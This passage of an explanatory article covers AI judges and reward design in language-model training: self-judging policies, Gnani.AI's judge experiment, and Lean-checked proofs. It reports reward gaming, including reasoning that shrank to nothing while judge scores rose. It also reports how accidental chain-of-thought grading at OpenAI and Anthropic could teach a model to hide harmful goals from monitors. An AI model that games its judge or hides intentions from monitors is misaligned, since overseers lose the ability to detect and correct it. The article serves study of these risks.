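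OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to check the proofs. Three of them marked each proof and agreed on whether it was correct. Brown, who has a degree in mathematics, said the proofs were beyond his ability to grade. Wei called their style "a little atrocious" and said the team hadn't optimised much for readability. This fits the finding by Kirchner and colleagues that training for correctness alone makes solutions harder to read. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them easier to read, but published the originals for transparency.

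OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. An ordinary reward for correct proofs doesn't teach a model to do this, because a wrong proof earns no less than a blank page, and the judge might accept it by mistake. Something in the training probably made giving no answer score higher than giving a bad proof. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for accurate self-assessment creates such an incentive, but OpenAI hasn't said what produced the behaviour in its own model.

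### Policies that judge their own answers

DeepSeek has disclosed more about its design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. When a program can't check the answers, the team now prepares training tasks with rubrics and has a generative reward model assess the answers. This replaces reward models that output only a number. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its writing and its judging.

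This design is attractive because the judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability. The team also says that it needs only a small, varied set of human labels and that its scoring is "highly robust". But the team doesn't report how often the judge agrees with experts or compare it with a separate judge. In smaller experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues improved a policy with rewards from an untrained copy of itself, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a policy can more easily fool a model similar to itself.

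A shared model also makes the reward harder to interpret. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in a month of training, the answers may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient. To find out, a developer could have each new version of the judge score the same set of expert-marked answers. If those scores rise too, the judge has changed.

The finished models were among the best judges in the tests by Kong and colleagues and by Ospanov and colleagues. However, a strong model might have done as well without being trained as a judge. The tests also used other models' proofs, so they don't show how well the finished models judge their own proofs.

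The judge's scores also affect the finished models only indirectly. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, with rewards suited to that field. It then trained one model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. A good result from the final model could therefore come from the rewards, the imitation or the specialists' initial training data.

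*Kimi K2* (2025), on a trillion-parameter model from another Chinese team, describes training with two kinds of reward. A program determines the reward when it can check the answer. For open-ended requests, the model evaluates its own outputs using what the team calls a "self-critique rubric reward". Ideally, the checkable tasks keep the model's judgement accurate, and this accuracy carries over to the open-ended ones. The overall results can't confirm that this happens, because the model was also trained with a new optimiser and on a large set of artificial tasks in which it practised using tools.

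### A good judge with bad side effects

The most candid account comes from the Indian company Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 32 billion parameters for English and eight Indian languages. The team tested judge training on an unreleased experimental version and compared it with the same model before that training.

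The judge started from Google's Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters. It reads two answers, reasons about them, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks one above the other. To train it, the team used about 98,000 labelled pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, together with other data. Two models had written the answers, and Google's Gemini Flash had chosen the better one. The judge's reward had four parts:

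- It gained 4 points for ranking the right answer higher.
- It lost points according to how far its two scores and its ranking were from the labels.
- It lost half a point if its scores contradicted its ranking.
- It got −8 if it gave no readable verdict. Any readable verdict earned at least −6 before a small adjustment, so a bad verdict was better than none.

The distance penalty is 1.2 × H(ranking error) + 0.6 × (H(first score error) + H(second score error)). H is the Huber loss, which is half the square of a small error and grows more slowly for large ones. If the judge picks the right answer but its ranking and both scores are off by 1, it earns 4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 2.8. In 78% of cases, all of the judge's attempts at a pair picked the same answer. Rewarding only the choice would have given those attempts the same reward and an advantage of zero, but the distance penalty let the judge keep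 learning from them.

On RM-Bench, a public test in which a judge must pick the better of two answers, the finished judge scored 90.8, while a larger judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. The smaller judge led by the most on hard cases, where the worse answer has the more attractive style (86.4 against 77.4), but it trailed in mathematics (93.9 against 96.9). Raj and colleagues say they have not compared its judgements with the preferences of people who speak Indian languages.

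They also found that limiting the length of the judge's output could change its score. The judge scored 88.3 on a second test, JudgeBench, but only 83.7 when it had to finish within 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes ran out of space before giving a verdict. They advise testing a judge under the token limit it will have in training.

For each request, the policy wrote 16 answers. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so the team arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each with its two neighbours, which took only 16. Each answer came first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancelled any preference the judge had for a position. However, a mediocre answer between two bad ones wins both its comparisons, while a good answer between two better ones loses both. The separate helpfulness scores may reduce this problem.

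The table shows how the policy's results changed, in points on each test's own scale.

| Test | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | +13.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | +8.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | +5.8 |
| Mathematics tests | Finding the right answer | +2.7 |
| Four question-answering tests | Giving a short answer found in a text | −24 to −38 |
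| FLORES-IN | Translation | −17 |

The four gains are good evidence that the training improved the policy's skills, since those tests don't depend on the judge. The losses have different causes. In the question-answering tests, the policy still found the answer about as often as before, but it now answered in full sentences, and the extra words lowered its score. In translation, it often copied the original text. For translation into English, the share of its outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The reward also included terms for consistent script, repetition and length, so the judge may not have caused all the losses.

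Exact checkers had caused a similar problem in the model the company did release. Their rewards didn't require the answer to be in the language of the request, and the share of Indian-language questions of this kind that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Any reward can damage a behavior it doesn't measure, even if it checks everything else accurately.

Raj and colleagues recovered 81% of the losses by training the policy to imitate its earlier version, word by word, on the policy's own answers. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics, but its score on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points. When the team instead moved the model's parameters further in the direction of the judge training, the question-answering losses grew by about a third.

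### Reasoning that shrank to nothing

The judge in this experiment saw only the answer, not the private reasoning before it, so the length of the reasoning drifted. The team tried three ways to control that length.

| Rule for the length of the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|
| A bonus for the shortest | The average fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score rose |
| A target, with less reward on either side of it | The reasoning became 60% shorter, and the score on AIME, a mathematics contest, fell by more than 25 points |
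| A penalty only above a generous limit | The judge's score held up without drawing the policy to a fixed length |

The rules about length caused the collapse, so this isn't evidence that judge training by itself makes a policy stop reasoning. But the judge didn't prevent the collapse, and the scores it gave rose as the reasoning disappeared. This suggests that the training requests rarely needed long reasoning or that the judge couldn't detect when answers got worse. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well. The mathematics gain in the earlier table comes from the version with the third rule.

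The team also tried taking 30% of the training problems from mathematics and multiple-choice questions with a program to check the answers. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all 16 attempts have the same result with probability

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

All the answers in a group get the same result about three times in 100,000 when the model solves the problem half the time, but 44% of the time when it solves the problem 95% of the time. Group-relative training can't learn from identical results, so the system discarded these groups, which made up 35–49% of those with checkable answers. It discarded none of the judged groups, because the judge always had to rank one answer above another. The intended 70:30 mixture of judged to checkable groups therefore became about 80:20, and the team stopped the run after 30 steps. They recommend measuring each reward's share after this filtering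 and choosing problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

### Keeping the judge away from private reasoning

Developers hide the private chain of thought from the judge so that it stays useful for monitoring, in which other models read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or mislead. If the text affected the reward, a policy could get a higher reward by leaving out such signs while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade the chain of thought.

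In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given the judges access to the policy's private reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. It discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect it and ran that system on past training. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

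OpenAI found no clear harm, and it had three kinds of evidence:

- Judges that saw the private reasoning agreed with judges that didn't about as often as two judges without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly.
- A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure.
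- In experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, various amounts of training didn't change the properties that OpenAI examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these tests to detect. The affected judge was used for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those answers, and the judge lowered the scores of only the answers that mentioned it. The penalty would then apply to about 15 answers in a million (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). Neither the comparison of judges nor the monitoring measure would be likely to reveal this. But if the whole training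 run covered ten trillion tokens, which the reviewer thinks possible, 15 in a million would still be about 150 million tokens, perhaps enough to teach the model not to mention the goal.

The reviewer put the chance of something like this at roughly 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably notice when the model planned a harmful action, because the model would have learned only to avoid mentioning the goal. The bigger problem would be losing the evidence that the model had such a goal. Before publication, OpenAI answered the reviewer's most important questions, but some of its claims still rest on information that it hasn't shared. A reader who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

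Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had affected a smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6.

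A developer who follows the rule can still grade the written solution, the final answer and any actions the model takes with tools. The developer loses little this way when grading a proof but more when grading a diagnosis, where the stated reasons may not be the ones that led the model to its conclusion. The rule also doesn't fully protect the private reasoning. Rewards for the written answer can change how a model reasons in private, and a new model may pick up bad habits when it learns from an older model's outputs. The reviewer thinks both could easily matter more than OpenAI's small accident. Gnani's length rules are a cruder example of the problem, since they made the private reasoning disappear even though no judge ever read it.

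### Two proofs, checked in different ways

Two mathematical results from 2026 show what happens after training, when somebody has to decide whether a new answer is right. Nine mathematicians checked the unit distance disproof by reading it. They could use their knowledge of the subject to skip routine steps and concentrate on those where an argument of this kind might fail. Their confidence is hard to measure, but it is based on understanding the proof well enough to see how it could be simpler.

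A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

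Lean replaces judgement by accepting only steps that follow fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2a and 2b, is even, the writer has to name a whole number that gives the sum when doubled. Lean can confirm that a + b works, because 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b, but it rejects a proof that names a × b, however persuasive the comments around it are. A long proof consists of many such steps. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks all of them in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and even if nobody understands it.

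Checking proofs in Lean removes the main weakness of an AI judge. A policy can't get a proof accepted by wording it confidently or naming the expected theorems, and a step introduced with "clearly" needs as much support as any other. Because Lean's checks are exact, researchers can also use them to label training data. But Lean only confirms that the code proves the formal statement at the top, so people still have to check other things, such as whether that statement matches the intended problem.

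The most important thing to check is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the statement is that every s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one to ζ(1) even though the function ordinarily has no value there. A small change to the definitions could make the theorem worthless. For example, if the statement covered only numbers whose real part is greater than 1, it would be easy to prove, because the zeta function is never zero there.

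People must also make sure that nothing is missing from the proof. Lean lets a writer put "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, or add an assumption without proving it. A single command lists every unproved assumption a theorem relies on, so this takes moments to check. The software could also contain a bug, or somebody could have tampered with the copy that produced the verdict. Checking the proof again on other machines, preferably with a separately written checker, makes it much less likely that either problem has led to a wrong verdict.

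Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the original proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. At ten seconds a line, the shorter version would take about five working weeks to read. Reading it would still leave the work that the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance problem, such as finding the main idea and asking whether a simpler route exists. Lean accepts a valid proof whether it is elegant or clumsy, so its check does not show whether there is a simpler one.

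Lean also needs a formal statement to start from, and most questions outside mathematics don't have one. Nobody can define in Lean what makes a treatment suitable for a patient or a research plan promising. OpenAI's olympiad team gave this limitation as their reason for training on proofs in ordinary language. They saw value in Lean for mathematicians, but Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formal proof does.
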